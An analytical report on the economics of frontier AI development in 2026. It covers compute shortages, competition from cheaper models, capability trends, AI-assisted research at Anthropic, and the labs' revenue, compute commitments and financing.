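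The 3.4-fold figure is for a model of fixed size, so it leaves out the supply that cheaper models add. If a new model did the same work as Kimi K2.6 with a third of the computing, existing chips could serve three times as many customers.

Chip sales do suggest a shortage. According to Taboga, Nvidia's quarterly revenue almost doubled in the year to April 2026. Tunguz quotes its chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that cloud companies had sold out of Nvidia's chips, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, as calling the demand Amazon already had for 2028 "striking". Both companies profit from this demand. An overview updated on 18 November and listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) also finds that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply.

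Rental prices are a better test, because the rent on a chip normally falls as newer ones come out. The newsletter FutureParty reported in April 2026 that rents for Blackwell chips had nearly doubled. If that is right, it is strong evidence of a shortage in the spring, but a lot of new capacity has opened since.

### How a shortage protects frontier developers

Suppose a frontier developer charges $1 a task and has enough chips for 100 million tasks a month, but its customers want 130 million. If customers move 20 million tasks to a cheaper model, they still want 110 million from the developer, which is more than it can supply. It still sells 100 million tasks, so its revenue stays at $100 million a month.

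If the same developer had enough chips for 150 million tasks, it could serve everyone, so it would sell 130 million tasks before the move and 110 million after it. Losing those 20 million tasks would cost it $20 million a month.

Substitution can still reduce a developer's revenue during a shortage, because it lowers the price the developer could charge. With an elasticity of 0.78, the developer could charge $1.40 and still sell all 100 million tasks, but only about $1.13 after 20 million tasks have moved away. Developers have often rationed use without raising prices, though. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic lowered its customers' usage limits at busy times and encouraged them to work at quieter ones. A developer that does this has already given up the higher price, so it loses little when some customers leave.

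A chip shortage can also push users to cheaper models. Epoch AI expects that when chips are scarce, the price of large models will rise, everyday users will move to smaller ones, and the largest models will go to the most valuable work. Frontier developers could then lose most token usage in the same year that they earn more than ever. In that case, the shift to cheaper models would be a sign of strong demand for frontier models.

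Prices in the second half of 2026 only partly fit this account. The most expensive models became more expensive, but from 17 August OpenAI's flagship, Sol, was also sold through OpenRouter at half price, and its use jumped. A developer that was turning customers away would have little reason to offer that discount, unless it wanted to win customers from a competitor. Anthropic cut the price of Opus a month later. Chips can be scarce worldwide while one developer has some to spare, because each company has rented its own supply in advance.

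Once chips are plentiful, frontier developers would face falling prices for open models as well as losing customers. Taboga points out that the price of an open model depends on the cost of renting chips, because anyone can host it. In the earlier example, a cloud company charged $20 for hosting and spent $15 of it on compute. If chip rents halved and the company passed on the whole saving, its price would fall to $12.50. A frontier developer that had agreed to a fixed rent for several years could not match that cut without giving up profit, and it would still be paying for chips its former customers no longer used.

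## Whether frontier capability can keep growing at its recent pace

A frontier developer with expensive chip contracts can still earn more than the companies that host open models, provided its models keep improving. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the length of task AI models can complete has been doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold in a year.

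### What the trend measures

Kinniment and colleagues at METR give the same tasks to people and to models. Most of the tasks are in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have answers that software can check. The researchers time skilled contractors on each task, then fit a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from how long the people took. A model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

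A 27-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish several times faster. The model's even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, and its chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third, so a customer gains nothing by retrying tasks in the second group.

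The estimated doubling time depends on which tasks METR uses. When METR (2026) changed its set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The new estimate is 3.6 months, or about 110 days, but the tasks have changed again, so the increase is poor evidence of a slowdown.

The top score on Epoch AI's capabilities index has been rising by 14 points a year, which suggests a similar pace. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that each five-point rise on the index corresponds to a doubling of the time horizon at 80% reliability. At 14 points a year, that time horizon would double every 4.3 months.

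Models do much worse on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026, agents completed 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, so their 50% horizon on this work was probably two or three hours. METR's figure of 27 hours is higher partly because its contractors start without knowing the project and take longer than an experienced employee would. Naam estimates that the 80% horizon is about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google.

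AI agents are also getting better at real work, though perhaps more slowly. OpenAI's agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, compared with 23% of tasks half as long in March. So the length of task they could do at a given success rate at least doubled in seven months. It would have nearly quadrupled if it had followed METR's trend.

### Why each increase in compute buys less

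Researchers describe the effect of extra compute with scaling laws, which relate the compute used in training to the errors a model makes. A simple one is

error = k × C^(−0.05)

where C is compute and k is a constant. Kaplan and colleagues measured an exponent close to this for language models in 2020.

| Training compute | Error remaining |
|---|---|
| 1× | 100% |
| 10× | 89% |
| 100× | 79% |
| 1,000× | 71% |
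| 1,000,000× | 50% |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 11% of the remaining error. Halving the error requires about a million times the compute, which would take nearly nine years to reach at the recent growth rate of fivefold a year.

A slightly lower error rate can make a large difference on a long task, because one mistake can ruin the whole task. A model that makes mistakes on 1% of steps and can't repair them would complete a 500-step task 0.66% of the time. If ten times the compute removed 11% of its mistakes, it would succeed 1.14% of the time, or almost three-quarters more often.

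Fewer mistakes alone can't explain METR's trend, though. In this example, the length of task the model completes half the time grows only from 69 steps to about 78. Making it ten times longer would require 90% fewer mistakes, which under the scaling law would take an unattainable 10^20 times as much compute.

Models can get around this by repairing their mistakes. If the model still goes wrong at 1% of steps but repairs 90% of its mistakes, its horizon is about 690 steps. If it repairs 95%, the horizon doubles to nearly 1,400. Reinforcement learning can teach this skill, which would barely change a model's score on a test of how well it predicts text.

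### Where the recent gains came from

OpenAI's models show how much the two kinds of progress can differ. The table uses figures from Kaplan, as reported by IT之家. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's version of the index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

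GPT-4.5 predicts text best but scores below the reasoning models o1 and o3. From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose 22 points while the text-prediction loss barely changed. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* notes that OpenAI's pretraining had improved little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from the larger GPT-4.5.

Then pretraining started to improve again. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fit two straight lines to the results OpenAI has published for its models since GPT-3.5, leaving out one internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. This result is uncertain because OpenAI measured the loss on a small amount of text from its own code, and the researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph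 is an artefact. If the acceleration is real, progress from pretraining, the older kind, has not run out.

Kaplan says that better algorithms, more than additional compute, have driven the improvement in models in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A million Nvidia H100s, each performing 400 trillion operations a second, could do that in under three days. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic probably had more computing power than that at the end of 2025, so the company's final training runs must use only a small part of it. Experiments and serving customers use much of the rest. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

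Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. Combined with fivefold growth in training compute, this is equivalent to using 30 times the compute. Each doubling of compute reduces error by a similar proportion, so the two contributions can be compared by their logarithms, and algorithms account for ln 6 ÷ ln 30, or 53%, of the progress. A developer that stopped increasing its training compute would therefore keep a little over half its pace, as long as its methods kept improving. Whitfill and colleagues would expect a slower pace, because in their model a developer also needs growing compute to find better methods.

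### What better algorithms do for rivals

Better algorithms can be cheap to develop. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, volunteers try to train a small language model as fast as possible on standard hardware. Since May 2024, they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold gain, through 82 separate improvements. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports METR's estimate that each 1% gain took about $2,500 of human work, which would put the labour cost of the whole gain at around $900,000. Getting the same speed by buying hardware would have taken 33 times as many chips. However, METR considers its estimate very uncertain, and tricks that work on a tiny model may fail on a large one.

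The speedrun's 82 improvements are public. Frontier developers keep their own methods secret, but ChinaTalk lists many ways these methods spread. Researchers write blog posts and talk at parties. Trailing developers can buy the same practice tasks and specialised data later, at lower prices, and spies can steal methods or the model itself.

Anthropic evidently thinks its methods are worth keeping secret. When METR investigated how AI was speeding up the company's research, Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that explaining the speedup risked giving others "a road map", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

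If progress comes mainly from better methods, frontier capability can keep growing with less compute than critics of frontier AI assume. But a lead built on methods lasts only until competitors learn them, though competitors would still need enough chips to use those methods at the same scale.

### Whether low-budget models will converge on the frontier

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach et al., 2025) argues that diminishing returns could eventually leave companies with little advantage in capability, even if they have far more compute than everyone else. In the paper's model, this happens even to companies that increase their compute exponentially faster than others, because each extra unit of compute reduces error so little.

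The scaling law above suggests how this might happen. Suppose a frontier developer starts with 1,000 times the compute of a low-budget one and increases its compute fivefold a year. The low-budget developer spends the same amount each year, but that money buys 30% more compute each year. Both get the sixfold yearly gain from better algorithms.

| Years from now | Low-budget error | Frontier error | Difference | Low-budget error ÷ frontier error |
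|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 5.4 |

The difference between the two models barely changes for five years and then shrinks, as Gundlach and colleagues predict. But the ratio between them keeps growing. A company that reads invoices loses money on each mistake, so it cares about the difference, and the frontier model becomes less and less worth its price. The ratio matters more when one unrepaired mistake ruins a task. The frontier model can do tasks 1.4 times as long as the cheap one at the start, and 5.4 times as long after 20 years.

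The table assumes that error can fall to zero, but some text is impossible to predict, so real models have a minimum error. If long tasks have a minimum error too, the ratio will also return towards one.

Evidence from 2026 is mostly against convergence so far. On the 17 public and private benchmarks that Epoch AI compared, the gap between open-weight and frontier models has grown since January 2025. OpenAI's pretraining loss has been falling faster, although diminishing returns should make it fall more slowly. The model of Gundlach and colleagues also covers only training to predict a fixed kind of text, which leaves out the reinforcement learning that lifted o3 so far above GPT-4o. But their argument is about the long run, and even in the table the difference takes more than five years to start closing, so two years of benchmark scores can't refute it.

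### AI that does AI research

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings from Anthropic's own models.

Even if Claude did that 26% instantly, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast if the other 74% took as long as before. A larger speedup requires AI to help people with the rest of the work too.

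Frontier capability seems to be growing at its recent pace. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's data and staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. Anthropic's staff said AI mostly assists researchers and seldom works alone.

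Scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index have been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they were before. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this acceleration. It very tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If that estimate is right, scores would be rising about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's contribution (1.9 minus 80% of the 0.9 increase).

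Naam is less impressed, partly because some of Anthropic's speed came from catching up with competitors. Naam also cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which rising spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. METR acknowledges that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent acceleration look larger. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees guessed that its latest model made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR gives these polls very little weight.

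Customers have not yet seen all of this progress. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of the models behind METR's findings finished training between July and October and had not been released. Without the newest models, the estimate was 1.7 times as fast, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

How much further the speedup can go depends on the work that AI still does badly. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. AI models also struggle with judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its researchers found none of the results clearly useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments,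 according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

METR has also compared AI and people on cost. In July it had six models try to speed up NanoGPT training, with a budget of up to $10,000 per run. No model was better value than people on budgets above $3,300, and several weren't at any budget. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 did best, with gains of about 1% and 1.5%. These results probably understate what agents can do now, because volunteers competing to speed up NanoGPT training had already found the easy improvements, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

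AI research assistants seem to help developers with a lot of compute most. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. Over 250 working days, that comes to $600,000 and $5.75 million. Even the lower figure is well above what a junior researcher at OpenAI earns. OpenAI pays only what it costs to run its own models, while a smaller competitor has to pay list price for the same help or use a weaker model.

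Coding agents also compete with experiments for chips. OpenAI asked researchers what share of their team's compute they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30%. A developer short of chips must run fewer agents or fewer experiments, which may be why compute can remain so valuable even when algorithms account for most of the progress.

A cheaper model could still take over the simpler parts of AI research. Monitoring a training run is repetitive work, much like the jobs companies already send to small models. If a trailing developer can automate its routine research cheaply, it will need frontier agents only for the hardest part, like any other business that routes simpler tasks to cheaper models.

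### Chips, power and construction

Frontier developers have been able to increase their compute faster than the world's total grows because they started with a small share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI had been quadrupling its computing power each year, while the world's total tripled in 2025. If both companies quadrupled their compute each year while the world's total tripled, a combined share of 20% would grow to 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five.

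At that point they could grow only as fast as the whole industry. For everyone to keep quadrupling, spending on chips and data centres would have to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

If a developer's compute tripled each year instead of quadrupling, and algorithms kept improving sixfold a year, its effective compute would grow 18-fold a year instead of 24-fold. On a logarithmic scale, that is about nine-tenths of the earlier pace (ln 18 ÷ ln 24 ≈ 0.91). Even if spending stopped rising, companies would keep adding chips, and the chips would keep improving.

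Electricity may limit growth sooner. OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later, and the company has forecast "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027. Twelve gigawatts, for example, is about the output of a dozen large nuclear reactors.

Chips also can't be used until there is a data center to house them. Epoch AI calculates that the world had the equivalent of 16 million H100s in operation at the end of 2025 if chips start running three months after they are sold, or 12 million if they start after six months.

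A one-time increase in the wait reduces supply once, after which supply grows at its old rate. A wait that keeps getting longer is more serious because it lowers the growth rate. If sales would otherwise triple the working supply every year, but the wait grew by three months each year, supply would grow only 2.3-fold a year. This would also affect companies that host cheaper models, so it could slow the whole industry without moving customers between models.

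METR found no sign that algorithms, data or compute would stop Anthropic's progress within 12 months. It has little confidence in this conclusion, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, and Anthropic redacted the analysis.

### Slowing down for safety

Developers may also decide to slow down. Amodei called for this on 12 September 2026, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's AI division supported him. President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it. METR, which was already inside Anthropic at the time, still found in October that the company was progressing at about twice its earlier rate.

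OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has since proposed that developers agree not to cross certain limits, based partly on pretraining loss, until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan objects that a limit on loss alone would have blocked GPT-4.5 before it blocked o3, which is more capable, and could push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning. He would rather combine several measures, including tests of finished models, outside auditors, and a waiting period before a developer uses a new frontier model to build the next one.

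A waiting period of that kind would slow research. If only the public release were delayed, researchers could keep using the model, but the developer would have to wait for the revenue. The effect of that delay on the developer's lead depends on how competitors learn. ChinaTalk argues that if American developers held back each model for an extra six months, Chinese developers would have less to learn from and the gap might hardly change.

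In the earlier payback example, a model that cost $10 billion broke even after eight months with a four-month lead. If its developer delays the release by three months and competitors can't catch up without studying the model, the developer still has a four-month lead and earns the money later. If competitors can catch up on their own, only one month of the lead remains when the model goes on sale, and the developer needs 17 months of sales to break even.

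## What happens to frontier development if sales fall short

A developer that needs 17 months of sales to recover the cost of a model has to pay its bills some other way until then. Revenue growth slowed at Anthropic and then at OpenAI in the second half of 2026, after both had agreed to buy hundreds of billions of dollars of compute.

Anthropic's revenue was $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that quarterly growth fell from about 144% to 47%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and almost 20% below its internal target, according to a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times (2026).

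Quarterly revenue can rise even when annualised revenue is flat. OpenAI earned about $10 billion in the third quarter and expected $13 billion in the fourth, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI revoit ses chiffres à la hausse* (2026). A full quarter at a rate of $50 billion a year would bring in $12.5 billion, 25% more than the third quarter. Annualised revenue is also an imprecise measure. OpenAI puts its advertising business at $3 billion a year, but Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026) explains that this figure annualises the sales of a single day, Cyber Monday, when Americans do much of their online Christmas shopping.

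### Why growth slowed

The table combines Willison's summer figures for annualised revenue with later ones from Huxiu and Hindustan Times.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| July (Anthropic) or August (OpenAI) | $65 billion | just over $40 billion |
| End of September | $71 billion | about $50 billion |
| End of October | $81 billion | – |
| End of November | – | about $50 billion |

Anthropic grew only 9% in August and September combined, while OpenAI was growing fast. In October, Anthropic grew 14% and OpenAI stopped growing. The two companies seem to be taking business from each other, and the timing of their model releases could explain it. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which matched Claude Fable 5.1 on a leading index at 40% of the cost per task. Nineteen days later, Anthropic released Opus 5.5, which was nearly as good as Fable 5.1 on most tasks at 40% of its price.

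If OpenAI's annualised revenue stayed at $50 billion throughout October, the two companies' combined figure rose from about $105 billion in the summer to $131 billion, so customers were still spending more on frontier developers as a group. Google was also competing again. It launched Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October at a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's token price. A business that moved from Astra to Argon may have wanted a better model, a cheaper one or both, and sales figures don't show which.

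The Journal's sources blamed much of OpenAI's trouble on its latest model, GPT-6.2, and did not mention cheaper models. But OpenAI released GPT-6.2 on 17 November, almost seven weeks into the flat period, so it cannot explain the flat sales in October. It may explain why sales did not recover at the end of November.

Higher benchmark scores bring in new spending only if customers like using the model. GPT-6.2 did well on some benchmarks, including Harvey's test of legal work, but on a test of coding agents it only equalled GPT-6 Astra and trailed Claude Fable 5.2. One early tester, the investor Matt Shumer, found it almost unusable for really complex tasks, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had a lot of work to do to make its models easier to work with. About two weeks after release, GPT-6.2 Astra accounted for 5.9% of spending on OpenRouter, compared with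 23.9% for GPT-6 Astra at the same stage.

Anthropic told investors that lower prices on new models and contract discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without the lower prices and discounts, revenue would have grown 52% instead of 47% if usage had stayed the same. That five-point difference is a small part of the fall in growth from 144%, and customers would probably have used less at the old prices.

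Some people argued, publicly or to thezvi, that demand dips in the summer. If so, the dip did not stop OpenAI's revenue from growing by nearly 50% in the same quarter.

Limited capacity explains Anthropic's third-quarter operating loss of $567 million better than it explains the slowdown. Anthropic said it had more demand than compute, so it rented extra chips on short contracts, which cost much more than long ones. Nolan also lists $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without these charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. If Anthropic was turning customers away, it could also have lost some to cheaper models without losing revenue.

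Several reports name cheaper models as a cause. Globes' *שווי מתחת ל־1.5 טריליון דולר?* (2026) relays a report by The Information that customers were cutting costs by moving to cheaper alternatives, including open models. Analysts cited by Inc. Russia blamed weaker demand from companies and a price war with OpenAI. In Buntz's *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* (2026), Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, called Anthropic "extremely expensive" and said Microsoft aimed to reduce and eventually end its payments to the company. Price is not the only motive, as startup founders in Hindustan Times' *A Backlash Against Anthropic Is Brewing in Silicon Valley* said they began turning to cheaper models after Anthropic released products that competed with other software companies.

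Cheaper models probably took some sales, but nobody has shown how many. Anthropic's reported revenue combines those losses with growth from other customers. Anthropic would have to publish how much less its existing customers spent on work they had moved elsewhere to separate the two. Competition between frontier developers fits the timing best, and price cuts had a small measured effect.

Blocking distillation also costs Anthropic sales. It told investors that 5% to 7% of its revenue came from companies distilling Claude, and that it expected this revenue to fall. At third-quarter revenue, that share comes to between $850 million and $1.2 billion a quarter, more than Anthropic lost to price cuts.

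### What Anthropic has agreed to pay

Anthropic had commitments of $895.4 billion on 30 September 2026, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to its revised prospectus, as quoted by Financial Express (2026). Spread evenly over seven to ten years, the length of many of the large contracts, the commitments would come to $90 billion to $128 billion a year. Its third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year. Anthropic acknowledges that it must increase revenue rapidly to meet the commitments.

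News reports have given very different totals.

| Reported total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $417 billion | Long-term commitments by early 2026 |
| $518 billion | Deals with six partners in a September draft of the prospectus |
| $542–567 billion | The $417 billion plus capacity reserved for 2028–2031 |
| $782–807 billion | Deals named in the public filing of 26 October |
| $895.4 billion | Anthropic's own total for purchases and leases on 30 September |

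Anthropic left the total for its computing contracts blank until November, so reporters added up the contracts they could see. Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) gives the lowest figure, and UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026) adds reserved capacity. The contracts also grew. In the draft described by CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* (2026), Anthropic could spend up to $84.5 billion renting chips from Elon Musk's SpaceX group, and by late October this had risen to $120.5 billion.

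That contract is also the easiest to leave. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) covers the deals one by one.

| Supplier | Amount | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | $161.2 billion | Only after a default |
| Google | at least $114.5 billion | Only if Google seriously breaks the contract |
| Amazon | at least $110 billion | Only if Amazon seriously breaks the contract |
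| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | Only if Microsoft breaks the contract or fails to deliver |
| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | Yes, with 90 days' notice from early 2027 |

Anthropic owes four suppliers about $431 billion whether or not it uses their chips. Its SpaceX contract will cost $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, once all the chips are running. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic earned $1.70 for every dollar it spent on compute in the third quarter, so it must have been spending about $10 billion a quarter on compute. Ending the SpaceX contract would save nearly that much each quarter. SpaceX can also end the contract, and might do so if it needed the chips.

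The payments are also uneven. About $70 billion is due within 12 months (Digitec, *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth*, 2026), while some payments run for almost two decades (IBTimes UK, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*, 2026).

Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered everything. If Anthropic still earned $1.70 per dollar of compute, its revenue would then be $175 billion. PYMNTS puts the company's 2028 target at $190 billion to $200 billion. To reach the middle of that range, revenue would have to grow about 15% a quarter, a third of its growth rate in Q3, so Anthropic can slow down a lot more and still roughly meet its target.

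Anthropic could survive a long stall in sales. If revenue stayed at October's rate of $81 billion a year, the company would be about $11 billion short in the first year after paying $70 billion for compute and about $22 billion for other costs. The estimate for other costs annualizes the third quarter's $5.5 billion, which excludes donation charges. Anthropic had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and Huxiu reports that it has since raised nearly $120 billion from its stock market listing and a private share sale.

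| Compute bill from the second year | Shortfall each year | How long the money lasts |
|---|---|---|
| $90 billion | $31 billion | almost 9 years |
| $103 billion | $44 billion | 6½ years |
| $128 billion | $69 billion | 4½ years |

These figures leave out interest and assume that customers stay. Many could leave quickly because they have no long-term contract, and five customers provide about a quarter of revenue. Shareholders might also object to years of losses long before the money ran out.

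### OpenAI has less time

OpenAI has signed up for around $750 billion of compute by the end of the decade, or more than $180 billion a year, which is nearly four times its annualised revenue. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* (2026) mentions criticism of OpenAI's "non-binding spending commitments", so some of this spending may be easier to reduce than Anthropic's contracts.

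OpenAI expects to spend $45 billion more than it takes in during 2026 and $40 billion more in 2027, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). The 2027 forecast assumes that revenue triples to $105 billion. If annualised revenue starts that year at $50 billion and grows at a constant percentage rate, it would have to reach about $190 billion by December for the year's sales to total $105 billion.

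OpenAI has also become more dependent on sales. In February, it expected about $62 billion in revenue and a $57 billion cash shortfall in 2027, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* (2026). Those figures implied $119 billion in spending, while the latest forecast implies $145 billion. The forecast shortfall is smaller only because OpenAI now expects $43 billion more in revenue.

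If OpenAI's revenue stayed at $50 billion and it still spent $145 billion in 2027, it would be $95 billion short that year. It had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, enough to cover a shortfall at that rate for about 16 months. But it would save some money by serving fewer customers, and it could scale back its plans.

Even the plan OpenAI showed investors earlier in the year needed a lot of outside money. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* (2026) puts planned compute and infrastructure spending at $856 billion between 2026 and 2030, slightly more than the $840 billion OpenAI expected to earn from customers. OpenAI needs investors to pay for a large part of its research, whereas Anthropic can pay for much of its own from sales, at least for now.

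### Whether lenders will wait for the revenue

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (August 2026) argued that money was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. As evidence, it cited Anthropic's plan, announced in November 2025, to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Anthropic's annualised revenue was then less than $9 billion, yet outside investors later lent nearly $50 billion for the project.

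Anthropic did not borrow most of this itself. For the chips, a company set up for the purpose borrows from investors, buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and Anthropic's rent repays the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, the investors have a claim on the chips, and Broadcom, which helps make them, covers part of any loss on $30 billion of the $34.5 billion borrowed. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on the largest part with Broadcom's support and demanded 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without it. The supported debt has a lower rate partly because of Broadcom's promise and partly because it is repaid first.

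A similar arrangement pays for the buildings. Five project companies borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centres for Fluidstack, which provides the capacity to Anthropic. Google covers part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying rent.

Lenders kept financing Anthropic after its slowdown became known. On 26 October, a group including Bank of America, Citi and Blackstone agreed to finance another $63 billion of equipment. According to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026), Broadcom guarantees only 72.5% of the outstanding amount. If Anthropic defaulted with $60 billion outstanding and the equipment sold for $30 billion, Broadcom would pay $13.5 billion and the lenders would lose $16.5 billion. In the earlier deal, only 13% of the debt had no support, so lenders seem to have accepted more risk this time.

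OpenAI has had more trouble raising money. In September it wanted at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. It has since lowered this to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI falling behind internal revenue target*, and Tom's Hardware reports that it had raised only about $15 billion. TechCentral.ie mentions a quarterly operating loss of around $13.5 billion and the lack of a credit rating, which makes cheap loans hard to get. But the round began before sales went flat in October and November, so investors doubted the valuation even while sales were growing. OpenAI can still raise money, though $15 billion is much less than the $122 billion it raised in March.

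The companies that support OpenAI's borrowing are also under strain. Nvidia guaranteed up to $105 billion for a data centre in Ohio that OpenAI is renting, and in late November the rating agency S&P warned that it might downgrade Nvidia. Oracle has borrowed heavily to supply OpenAI with about $300 billion of compute, and in early December the cost of insuring its debt against default reached a record. Epoch AI's argument depends on an established supplier promising to cover losses, and that promise is less reliable when the supplier's own credit is in doubt.

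Borrowing can also become more expensive when sales fall short. Broadcom has agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion towards its lease payments at 9% interest. If Anthropic doesn't meet certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13%, which would cost an extra $1.7 billion a year if it had borrowed the full amount. Some defaults could make a large part of its lease payments due immediately and limit its use of the loan, according to KSL's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*.

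So Epoch AI's conclusion has held up well for Anthropic, but money could become the limit for OpenAI within a year or two if its sales don't start growing again.

### What developers would cut

Anthropic and OpenAI use most of their compute for research. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute, of which at most 27% served paying customers and at least 66% went to training, research and internal use. Jacobs reports in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* that OpenAI spent $19.2 billion on research and development that year and $7.5 billion on the direct costs of its sales. A developer that needs to cut its compute spending substantially will therefore have to cut research.

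If sales fell short, Anthropic could at first do more research with chips it has to pay for anyway, because it runs all its compute as one pool. Losing a quarter of its work for customers would free enough chips to increase research compute by about 10%.

If sales fall short because a developer lacks chips, it could move compute from research to serving customers. Anthropic earned almost $7 in the first half of the year for every dollar of compute it used to serve paying customers. At that rate, moving $100 million of compute from research could bring in nearly $700 million if customers were waiting. A developer under pressure to report higher sales would find that hard to resist, and its next model might arrive later. Moving compute wouldn't help a developer whose customers had left for cheaper models, because no customers would be waiting to use it.

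Anthropic would make larger cuts by signing fewer new contracts. It usually buys compute 12 to 18 months ahead, so signing fewer contracts at the start of 2027 would reduce its supply in the first half of 2028. The SpaceX contract is an exception, because Anthropic could give it up within months. When customers switch to cheaper models, frontier development may therefore slow a year or more later, by which time sales may have recovered.

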